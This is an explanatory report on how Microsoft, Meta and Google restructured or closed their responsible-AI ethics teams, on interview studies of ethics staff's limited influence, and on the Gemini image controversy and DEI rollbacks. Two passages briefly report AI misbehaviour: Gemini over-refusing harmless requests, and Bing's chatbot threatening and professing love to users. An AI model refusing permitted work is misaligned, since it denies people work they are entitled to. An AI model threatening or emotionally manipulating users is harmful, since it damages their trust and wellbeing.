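Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the Ethics and Society team helped designers apply them. The team was part of the AI organisation and had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagine how a product might hurt people. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee says that colleagues would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies".

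In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They warned in a memo that the tool could threaten artists' livelihoods. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they created.

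In the memo, the team presented much of this as a business problem. They wrote that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand, and that the risk was serious enough to "require redress" before that happened. They proposed that Microsoft block prompts that named living artists and create a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for that artist's name.

Microsoft launched the tool in a few test countries in October 2022. Employees said the company had adopted neither proposal. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it did not say what it changed. The team had seen the product early and understood the problem, but it could only advise.

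In the same month Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, said in a recorded meeting that the pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, so most of the team would move to other parts of the organisation. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. "I don't think I will," he answered. He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its energy going into the product teams.

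On 6 March 2023 the remaining members joined a video call with Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was closing their team after all.

The recording is better evidence than most explanations of these closures, which come from press offices or from people who have lost their jobs. It shows that the hurry to release OpenAI's models caused the October cut, but not whether Microsoft wanted ethics staff out of the way or wanted them in the teams that were rushing to release products. Montgomery gave the second explanation, and most of the people he moved did stay at Microsoft. But he did not say that staff in product teams would have any power to slow a release, which was the concern of the employee on the call. Microsoft had a lot to gain from the models, and told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

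The Office of Responsible AI survived, and Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks. Microsoft told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that it had enlarged the Office and, over six years, increased the number of people in product teams dedicated to its AI principles.

Microsoft lost the group that turned general rules into advice for particular designs. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI could not prevent every bad launch. The company released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and limited the length of conversations after users soon drew threats and declarations of love from it. No one can say whether a 30-person Ethics and Society team would have caught this. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, told US regulators and the company's board that a later version of its image generator produced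 violent pictures and sexualised images of women. He said he had urged the company for three months to withdraw it. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts only after he went public.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

The Responsible AI team, which had begun in 2018 as Facebook's Society and AI Lab, lasted longer than Responsible Innovation. It mainly built tools for measuring bias. Meta (2023) describes a collection of more than 45,000 videos of people of different ages, genders and skin tones that researchers could use to check whether a system worked equally well for all of them. The company also released two datasets for finding bias in language models, covering race, disability, age and gender identity. To compare how Instagram treated users of different races, it surveyed some of them about their race and split the encrypted answers among several outside institutions, so that nobody, including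 Meta, could read any one person's reply.

In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved its Responsible AI team into a group called Social Impact, as Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reports. Another restructuring in 2023 left "a shell of a team", according to Business Insider, which said the team had had little autonomy and faced a lot of bureaucracy.

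In November 2023 Meta dispersed the remaining members of its Responsible AI team, sending some to its generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies" and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* conceded that the move made some sense but inferred that Meta, which was behind its rivals in generative AI, was putting speed before safety. Meta had itself put some distance between the team and its products in 2022, when it moved most of its applied AI teams to product groups but sent this one to Social Impact.

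### Google's two transfers

Google's Responsible Innovation team had more influence over launches than the other teams in the table. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018, after the protests over the Pentagon contract, to check projects against the company's new AI Principles. In *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Dave (2024) reported for WIRED that the team of about 30 did more than 500 reviews in 2023. It sometimes blocked projects, and had stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis that could have been used to make deepfakes. Its review of Google's chatbot Bard led the company to limit the bot's use of personal pronouns so users would be less likely to treat it as human.

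The weakness of Google's AI Principles review was that it was optional for most product teams, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review.

In 2022 Google moved the team into its compliance office, part of the global affairs division, and described the change as more centralised governance. Some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its users. In January 2024 Gennai left the job, and Google split the team, sending 90% of it to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and is also in global affairs. Dave's sources knew of no layoffs. Google said the change would "strengthen and scale" the work but declined to explain who would now review projects. By then DeepMind had its own council for reviewing the most advanced models, including Gemini, so the team had already lost its role in reviewing the most important launches.

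The second transfer involved the research division's ethics teams, which Marian Croak had overseen since 2021. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described her appointment as an attempt to stabilise the teams. Members of the teams helped develop the Monk Skin Tone scale with Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard. The scale has ten shades, while *Gender Shades* used six skin types, and Google released it in 2022 for anyone to use in testing.

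In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the research division's responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. Two months earlier, Google had suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people because the model produced historically absurd images, such as Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms, and Pichai had promised structural changes. In a memo published by Google, he wrote that the move would make accountability clearer and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". He also announced standard launch requirements for AI features and more testing, which may have mattered more than the move.

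Pichai ended the memo by telling staff that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google had just dismissed 28 employees over sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, and the passage was not about the ethics teams. But employees considering a repeat of the 2018 protests now knew they could be dismissed. In August 2026 Google was again moving responsibility staff out of DeepMind.

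### Do embedded staff achieve more?

Meta, Microsoft and Google all defended these changes by making versions of the argument that ethics staff achieve more when they work beside the people who build things. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made this argument about AI work in general when he announced the break-up of the company's central AI organisation. A central group may build a good tool, but each product team must then fit it into its own code, around its own deadlines. Bosworth wrote in a Meta post (2022) that this "last mile" could be too far for product teams to cover. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) noted that Google and Microsoft also wanted to get machine learning out of their research units.

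The argument fits earlier experience at Google, where Margaret Mitchell sometimes had to write fixes for product groups herself. Team size also matters. Google's Responsible Innovation team handled roughly 17 reviews a year per member, or about three weeks per review, and no group of 30 could follow every product at a company that large. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics and engineering teams both gain from understanding each other's goals and constraints.

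The main objection is that embedded staff answer to product managers. At Microsoft, Montgomery moved ethics staff into teams that, according to the recording, were under pressure to ship OpenAI's models as fast as possible. Embedded staff may also see only their own product, which was Stewart's argument for having a general practitioner. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had been impressed by how widely Microsoft spread ethical principles through the company, but she told Meyer that this was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team.

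Working with product teams does not protect an ethics team from dismissal either. According to TechPoint, Twitter's ethics team left its "research silo" around 2020 to work with product teams, but Musk still dismissed it.

None of these companies published the evidence that would settle the matter, such as how many launches their embedded staff delayed or changed. The best-documented result comes from Meta's advertising system. Even when an advertiser wants to reach everyone in a city, the system chooses who sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will click on it. Journalists and academics had shown that this could skew the audience for housing and job advertisements by race and sex. In June 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a correction, the Variance Reduction System.

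The system compares the audience an advertisement gets with the audience that was eligible to see it. For each demographic group, let *e* be the group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind its members had recently seen on Meta, and *d* its share of the times this advertisement appeared. The variance is then

½ × the sum of |*e* − *d*| over all groups.

If men and women should each get 50% of the showings, but men get 60% and women 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in Meta's automatic auctions to bring the shares closer together. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81%.

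An outside reviewer found that Meta met its targets for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, was more critical. It compared pairs of identical advertisements, one run with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people, and reaching each person cost more.

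An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose Meta shows an ad for a flat to 600 men and 400 women, once each. It then changes the mix, showing the ad to 500 men once each and to the same 400 women a total of 500 times. The variance falls from 10% to zero, but no more women have seen the ad and 100 fewer men have. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, for less money. They note that Meta proposes and pays the official reviewer, subject to the government's consent, and that the reviewer works from figures Meta supplies.

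This still reduced skew, and the work continued after Meta dispersed the Responsible AI team. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) records that Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023, weeks before it dispersed the team, and passed its second outside review in December, weeks afterwards. The settlement covered only housing, so Meta made the extension voluntarily.

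But the case is weak evidence for embedding. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), several dozen engineers, lawyers, researchers and civil rights specialists had worked on advertising fairness for years, much of that time while the central teams still existed. Meta was also under court oversight, which the Justice Department said would last until 27 June 2026, so a manager who wanted to drop the project before then would have had to explain the decision to a judge. The case is better evidence of what fairness staff can do when the law supports their work, whichever team they are in.

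The central teams did not have a strong record against their employers' commercial interests either. The memo about Bing Image Creator came from a central team, and its main proposals failed. Embedded staff probably do better with faults that a product manager also wants fixed, such as the pronouns in Gmail's suggested replies. Under either arrangement, researchers had little chance of pushing through a fix that would delay a launch or make a product less popular, unless someone more senior agreed with them. Google's Responsible Innovation team, which did block releases, is the best counterexample. Kompella advises his clients to combine the two arrangements, as Microsoft does now.

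### Were these just ordinary layoffs?

The closures came during the technology industry's largest wave of layoffs in two decades. Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce, in November 2022, and Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* puts the Microsoft cuts at about 5% of the company's staff, but its Ethics and Society team lost all seven members.

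That comparison is less damning than it looks, because companies often cut whole units instead of taking a few people from each. Meta's November layoffs removed a 50-person machine learning research team called Probability, according to VentureBeat. Its members worked on subjects such as statistical modelling and chip design, not ethics. So a company may cut an ethics team in a round of layoffs because it is one of many small groups without a product of their own.

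Layoffs cannot explain most of the cases, however. Microsoft made its deepest cut to Ethics and Society three months before it announced the 10,000 job losses, and Montgomery attributed that cut to pressure to release products. Meta reassigned the staff of its Responsible AI team, and Google apparently laid off no one when it split Responsible Innovation. Moving researchers to DeepMind did not obviously save money. Only Twitter's cut and Microsoft's final one look like straightforward layoffs, though Meta's Responsible Innovation partly fits that description.

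Cost is a poor explanation even at Microsoft. If each of the team's seven members cost $300,000 a year, a guess that includes overheads, cutting them saved $2.1 million a year, and the company had put about $11 billion into OpenAI. The saving would have been similarly small for almost any seven of the 10,000 people laid off, but Microsoft's managers still had to choose which teams to cut, and in early 2023 they decided the company could do without this one.

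### What the headlines missed

Press coverage may also have made the decline look worse than it was, because news outlets report closures but rarely report quiet hiring. Fortune (2022) wrote in November 2022 that the original responsible innovation teams were "vanishing", citing Meta and Twitter. In March 2023, the *Financial Times* published a longer list that added the ethics unit at Twitch, Amazon's streaming service. Other outlets had already reported many of the cases on that list, so a reader could easily read about the same closure several times. Google called the claim that it had cut responsible AI jobs "inaccurate" when Bove asked about it.

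Headcounts would be a better guide, and Microsoft published some. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in May 2023, two months after the closure of Ethics and Society, that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of the year Microsoft counted more than 400, over half of them full time, so the full-time staff had grown by at least half in a few months. Microsoft decides whom to count, and some of the growth may come from new job descriptions, but an increase of this size makes it unlikely that the company was giving up on responsible AI.

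The critics were right in a narrower sense, because the teams that shrank or disappeared were the ones with their own leaders and enough independence from a product to question whether the company should release it. The jobs that grew were mostly in governance, testing and product work. A company's total responsible AI staff can therefore rise while the number of people in independent teams falls, and no company has published figures that separate the two.

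Several of the surviving groups were still at work in 2026. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is the clearest case of growth, now handling more than three times as many sensitive-use reviews a month as in its first 18 months. Google's responsibility team at DeepMind had about 90 members when the company decided to move it. Meta never rebuilt Responsible Innovation under that name, but it has been hiring people to test its models. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta recruited three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, to stress-test and improve its safety measures. They specialise in the security of AI systems, which is closer to safety research than to the fairness work that Meta's earlier teams did.

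## What studies of ethics staff found about their influence

Companies rarely publish how often their ethics staff delay or change a product, so the best evidence comes from researchers' interviews with them. Interviewees have described much the same situation since 2019. They can usually find and measure a fault in a product, but they have no power over the people who decide whether it gets fixed.

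### Who the researchers talked to

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd wrote about "ethics owners", people responsible for ethics across several departments in technology companies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues called similar people "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for the work themselves. The table compares the samples in these two studies with those of Rakova and colleagues and of Ahlawat and colleagues.

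| Study | Date | Interviews | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Published 2019 | 17 people from companies with over 1,000 staff and a base in California | Fieldwork and documents |
| Rakova and colleagues | Interviews in late 2019 | 26 people from 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | A workshop with 13 small groups |
| Ali and colleagues | Published 2023 | 25 people, four of them in machine learning jobs without an ethics role | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars |
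| Ahlawat and colleagues | Interviews from February to July 2023 | 26 people from eight companies, all in the US | None |

The studies include 94 interviews in total, though some people may have taken part in more than one study. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to find 25 who would take part. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive employers are probably underrepresented. The researchers also heard far more from ethics staff than from the product managers those staff were trying to persuade. A few of the researchers were insiders. Rumman Chowdhury worked on the study by Rakova and colleagues while at the consultancy Accenture, and later led Twitter's ethics team.

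A much larger review supports their main finding. For *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) read 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they had little reason to exaggerate the industry's failings. But a count of studies that mention this complaint doesn't measure how many companies it applies to.

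### Principles that don't reach the product

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations under outside pressure adopt policies that barely affect their daily work. A head teacher may announce a programme to improve teaching, for example, but seldom visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. Sociologists call this decoupling, and Ali and colleagues argue that it explains much of what happens to AI ethics.

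Ali and colleagues expect AI companies that promise to test their products for bias to run the tests, file the results and release the products unchanged more often than they skip the tests. Outsiders would treat a missing test as a broken promise, but they can't easily tell whether testing has made a product fairer. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, the ethics team had added a fairness measure to the system engineers used to compare versions of a product. "Getting it included is one thing," a team member said, "having people take action on it is another."

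Metcalf and colleagues trace part of the problem to the familiar tools, such as checklists and software toolkits, that ethics owners offer engineers to win their cooperation. A team that has completed the checklist may feel it has dealt with the ethics. Metcalf and colleagues compare this with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers and managers followed their risk procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. NASA at least knew which outcomes it could not tolerate, such as the death of a crew, whereas technology companies had no such formal limit.

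Companies can also benefit from publishing AI principles even if their product teams don't follow them. Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that outside criticism was a main reason their job existed. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) compared the AI principles of more than 8,700 firms with the firms' job advertisements, research papers and patents. They concluded that competition for AI scientists, who tend to favour responsible AI, also pushes firms to adopt principles.

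Decoupling is a milder charge than ethics-washing because it does not require anyone to be dishonest. Sometimes the people who build products don't know that the company has ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team there. A director at another large company told them that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. The second point was reasonable, but he also said that he had never noticed a fairness problem close to a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

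### One product team at a time

Ethics staff who can't order changes need product teams to agree to work with them. They first have to find out what the teams are planning, often through personal contacts, because nobody is obliged to tell them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the teams that agreed tended to include someone with a personal interest in ethics and enough time to help. Even a willing team may give poor access. One group of ethics staff couldn't test a product as customers would experience it and had to write scripts to scrape its outputs.

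Serious conflict usually starts when the ethics staff propose a fix, because fixing a fault, unlike measuring it, may delay the launch or remove a feature. One scientist joined a major launch to help reduce its potential harms and learned that the product would ship in three months regardless. "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," the scientist was told. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

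Some negotiations end in a compromise. On one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it thought this would spoil an exciting feature, but it accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. Other negotiations end in a quick fix, as when one company, before public demonstrations of its new products, introduced a list of blocked terms so hastily that it broke other systems.

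Ali and colleagues interviewed people who were careful about how they approached engineers and product teams. One, whom they call Kate, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and offered instead to help them "make a better product". Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said she needed engineers' help but could not message them too often.

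Nine of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their main contribution as supplying good analysis, and thought others were better placed to make the final decision. One of them was frustrated when product teams cut corners to save time, but still thought it right for product managers to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness.

Persuasion produces uneven results. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent teams and spent their time with those who welcomed them, so the products that most needed attention may have received the least. Better tools would not solve this. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research inside a company that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. The researchers planned to improve the company's templates, checklists and audits, but after sitting in on meetings they decided the more pressing problem was that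 staff felt the process had little to do with them and resisted using it. They conducted only five formal interviews, all at that company, but their finding fits the earlier studies.

### What companies reward

An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology workers' incentives came from revenue, launches and user engagement, such as clicks. Many companies choose a "North Star" metric, a single number that every team is supposed to help raise. Someone once told Dave that if he persuaded the chief executive to adopt such a metric for ethics, it would change everything.

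Without a metric for prevented harm, a product manager who delays a launch to fix a problem gives up something the company measures for something it doesn't. If the fix works, the harm never happens, and nobody can show how bad it would have been. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that leaving a product alone would cost the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before.

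Engineers who agreed to measure fairness often asked for a target. One interviewee remembered them asking whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. The question was sensible, because engineers need to know when a job is finished, but there was often no answer in the law or in research.

Metrics that count users also disadvantage small groups. Suppose a voice assistant works so badly for 1% of its customers that they never use it. If a fix led them to use it as much as everyone else, total use would rise by only about 1%. A manager with a target of 5% growth this quarter would probably choose another project, even if the fix would greatly help those customers. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of a similar case at a social media company, where an engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life. The product team objected that this content was too small a part of the platform to affect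 the main metrics.

Of the 26 people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues, 11 volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Deng and colleagues found some improvement, and several recent studies describe companies that include documenting AI systems in employees' performance targets.

### Reorganisations

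Persuasion works best between people who know each other, but technology companies reorganise often, and an ethics worker who has spent a year winning an engineer's trust has to start again when either of them moves. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not find out what earlier staff had learned, which might have helped him avoid repeating projects others had attempted. Ali and colleagues link these reorganisations to "agile" development, in which companies divide work into small tasks, release new versions quickly and change direction often.

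Reorganisations and layoffs can also remove the ethics team itself. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews in early and mid-2023, soon after Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team. Several interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part, and one said that such a team's work "really can be wiped out overnight". The timing may have made the answers more pessimistic than they would have been in 2021. At one company that had laid off a senior ethics employee, a volunteer was informally asked to continue some of the work.

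### How the risk falls on individuals

Ali and colleagues call the result "individualization of risk". If no procedure requires anyone to stop a harmful product, whoever notices the harm has to decide whether to speak up. That person is often too junior to stop the product, and must ask colleagues to miss a deadline that their promotions may depend on. Sam, a former employee of a large technology company, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it", because the process had no place for such objections.

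Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Rakova and colleagues noticed that some interviewees' voices changed when they talked about ethical conflicts or accountability. A few described stress, and some left their organisations within a year of the interview. Volunteers sometimes risked their careers by investigating bias in systems that were about to be released. In several cases, their findings led the company to create a full-time team.

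The evidence that women and racial minorities face greater risks comes mainly from Ali and colleagues. Ayesha, a Black woman they interviewed, said that the people most committed to ethics work tended to come from marginalised groups, because their own experience of discrimination made the problems feel more serious. She often felt she had to speak up about the company as a whole as well as her own team. Some of the hostility she met reminded her of white supremacist and misogynist discussions online, but she felt she had to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

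This evidence suggests that people from marginalised groups raise more objections and meet more hostility when they do. It doesn't show whether companies punish them more severely than white men for the same objection. About half of the interviewees were white and 60% were men, and the study did not compare what happened to their careers. Research on why minority workers leave AI teams doesn't show this either. But even a company that punished every objector equally would harm minority staff more if they objected more often.

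Later research has done little to settle the matter. Deng and colleagues found that only 43% of the studies they reviewed reported participants' gender and race, and many of those noted that their samples included too many white men from Western countries.

### Research output and its use

Other researchers have tried to measure companies' commitment to responsible AI from the outside, by counting publications. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, analyzed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. They found that most AI firms did little or no responsible AI research, meaning research on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI. The leading firms published much less responsible AI research than conventional AI research, and their work covered a narrower range of topics than that of universities.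 Companies' patents rarely cited responsible AI research, which suggests that it had little effect on the technology they developed.

Patents are a slow and incomplete measure of influence, however. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), from the research company Nokia Bell Labs, used a language model to identify responsible AI papers among 200,000 papers published from 1980 to 2022. A small, highly cited subset had appeared in patents or code repositories, which took about a year for code but up to eight years for patents. Most fairness research is recent, so a study of patents will miss some of its influence. It will also miss changes that nobody would patent, such as the one to Gmail's suggested replies.

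*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined research on generative AI. After adjusting for shared authorship, it found that 67 corporate papers, or 4% of the corporate total, dealt with high-risk areas of use, compared with 217 university papers, or 6%. Six corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with effects on people's behaviour, and none of these covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. Universities neglected the same subjects as companies, so commercial interest can't fully explain the gap. But companies can see how millions of customers use a product, so their neglect of these subjects is a greater loss.

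These figures cover only published research. A company could study a harm thoroughly without publishing the results, or publish many papers and ignore their findings. The interviews suggest that both happen, but counting papers can't show how often.

### What has improved

Deng and colleagues found that practices had changed between the older and newer studies. Before 2022, researchers often met developers who had never tested a system for fairness, or who had discovered a bias by accident. In studies published since 2023, many described regular testing procedures, and specialists had their own job titles. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different samples, although the interviewees may also have learned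 what they were expected to say.

Awareness of bias has grown faster than knowledge of how to measure or reduce it. Several studies found that people who used fairness software did not understand the measures it offered. Some users applied every available measure and then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Others deleted sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from the remaining information.

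Most of the studies in the review concern older systems that make predictions, such as credit scores, and very few look inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next. Most of what is known about ethics and safety staff at these companies comes from people who have resigned and from the companies themselves.

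### When ethics staff succeed

Regulation is the most reliable help for ethics staff. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in advertising or on documents that the law required. A law can help even before it takes effect, because companies hire staff and write policies in anticipation.

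But legal pressure also narrows the work. One interviewee's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved it to compliance. The interviewee said the team was now doing the right thing for the business but not for the people who would use the products. A vague law may also produce only paperwork. Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, recruitment and health care, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied, often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

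Customer demand is another effective argument for ethics work. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once staff could show that customers wanted it. Companies that buy language models also want them to avoid false or abusive answers, so ethics staff and product managers can agree to address those faults. The argument works less well when the customer is not the person at risk. For example, an employer may buy software that ranks job applicants, but the rejected applicants are not the supplier's customers.

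Executives who support ethics staff can pay for things the staff can't get through persuasion, such as a new dataset or more engineers. They can also settle arguments with product teams. But they can leave, as they did at Google and Meta, or change their minds.

Some interviewees said that elections and bad publicity briefly gave ethics staff much more power to intervene. Others used the threat of a scandal, asking in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. Occasionally a temporary measure lasted, as when one engineer's system for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content during tense periods grew into a permanent project.

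Mandatory review does the most to reduce ethics staff's dependence on personal contacts. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, reviews were voluntary at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Senior leaders later made the reviews compulsory. Where review is mandatory, product teams submit documents at several stages, and reviewers can require essential changes before release and leave fixes that take longer for a later version. Because teams know the review is coming, they have a reason to think about harm earlier.

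Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they had more success when a product was still an idea than after engineers had trained the model. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability and AI based on 25 interviews at one multinational company, found that teams mostly followed their own policies from day to day. Company-wide rules mattered especially at launches and compliance reviews, when changes may be expensive.

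Successes are probably more common than the public record suggests, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues observed. To find out more, Ahlawat and colleagues propose that companies that measure bias whenever they update a product count how often the result exceeds the company's own limit and a manager approves the update anyway.

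## Diversity and fairness as a political dispute, 2024 to 2026

Ethics staff sometimes won arguments by warning colleagues that a biased product could cause a scandal, but in February 2024 Google faced a scandal over a product it had altered to reduce bias.

### Gemini's image generator

At the start of that month, Google let its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people. Earlier image generators had often exaggerated the stereotypes in the web pictures they learned from. In 2023, Bloomberg asked one of them, Stable Diffusion, for pictures of judges. About 3% showed women, although 34% of American judges were women.

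Gemini's pictures went wrong in the other direction. Users got pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and Gemini appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

In the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice-president, gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the product to show a range of people when a request left their ethnicity open, such as "someone walking a dog". But it had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a scene from a particular period. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

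Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to the *Washington Post* that Google might have added words about ethnicity to users' requests without showing them. Users of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had found signs of the same method in 2022. Adding such words does no harm when the request is for "a doctor", but it produces historically inaccurate images when the request is for "a German soldier in 1943".

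Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* noted that some critics blamed a company culture that put diversity ahead of accuracy, while others saw a clumsy attempt at a reasonable goal. Mitchell argued in *Time* that the problem was too little ethics work, and that specialists would have listed the ways people were likely to use the product, including for historical scenes, and planned for each.

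Google has not published who designed or tested the tuning, so it is unclear how far ethics staff were responsible. Only weeks before the launch, Google had split its Responsible Innovation team, which had previously blocked image generators. This fits Mitchell's argument, but that team might have missed the problem too. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes an ethics review of realistic pictures of people, in which staff weighed the benefits for small businesses against the risk of deepfakes, a different danger from the one that embarrassed Google. The company brought back pictures of people in August 2024, first for paying users.

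### The end of diversity targets

Large technology companies began to cut their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes before Donald Trump returned to office. Google and Meta both shrank their DEI teams in 2023, according to ESG Dive. That June, the Supreme Court ended the use of race in university admissions, and conservative groups began to challenge similar practices at companies.

Meta closed its main diversity programmes on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump's inauguration. In a staff memo, reproduced in Axios' *Read: Meta's memo to employees rolling back DEI programs* (2025), it ended the Diverse Slate Approach, a rule meant to put candidates from under-represented groups on the shortlist for each job. Meta also closed its DEI team, replaced its equity training and stopped seeking out minority-owned suppliers. It had already dropped its targets for women and ethnic minorities.

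In the memo, Meta said that recent Supreme Court decisions signalled a change in how courts would treat DEI, and that the term had become "charged" because some people took it to mean preferential treatment. Axios saw the decision as part of Meta's effort to win over the incoming administration. Platformer's *Meta just killed its diversity, equity and inclusion program* pointed out that Meta had loosened its rules on dehumanising speech about transgender people and racial minorities only days earlier. No executive order yet required Meta to end the program, so the legal reason can explain the decision better than it explains the timing.

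Google had a stronger legal reason when it abandoned its hiring targets on 5 February. It sells to the government, and on 21 January Trump had signed an order requiring government contractors to affirm that they would not engage in "illegal DEI", according to ESG Today's *Google Eliminates DEI Goals*. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a false statement could cost a company three times the government's losses. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) explained that the order did not define which programmes were illegal. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise dropping any that were doubtful. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Justice Department was using the Act to investigate several companies' diversity programmes, including Google's.

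Google also gave a business reason, saying it was reviewing programmes that "raise risk, or that aren't as impactful as we'd hoped" (Jackson, 2025, *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals*). It deleted from its annual report a promise to make diversity, equity and inclusion "part of everything we do".

In 2020 Google promised to raise the share of leaders from under-represented groups by 30% by 2025, and in 2023 it announced that it had succeeded. Liedtke reports that the combined Black and Hispanic share of its leaders rose from 6.3% in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, an increase of about half from a very low start. Because the target was close to its deadline and Google said it had already met it, ending it mainly meant that Google would not set a new one.

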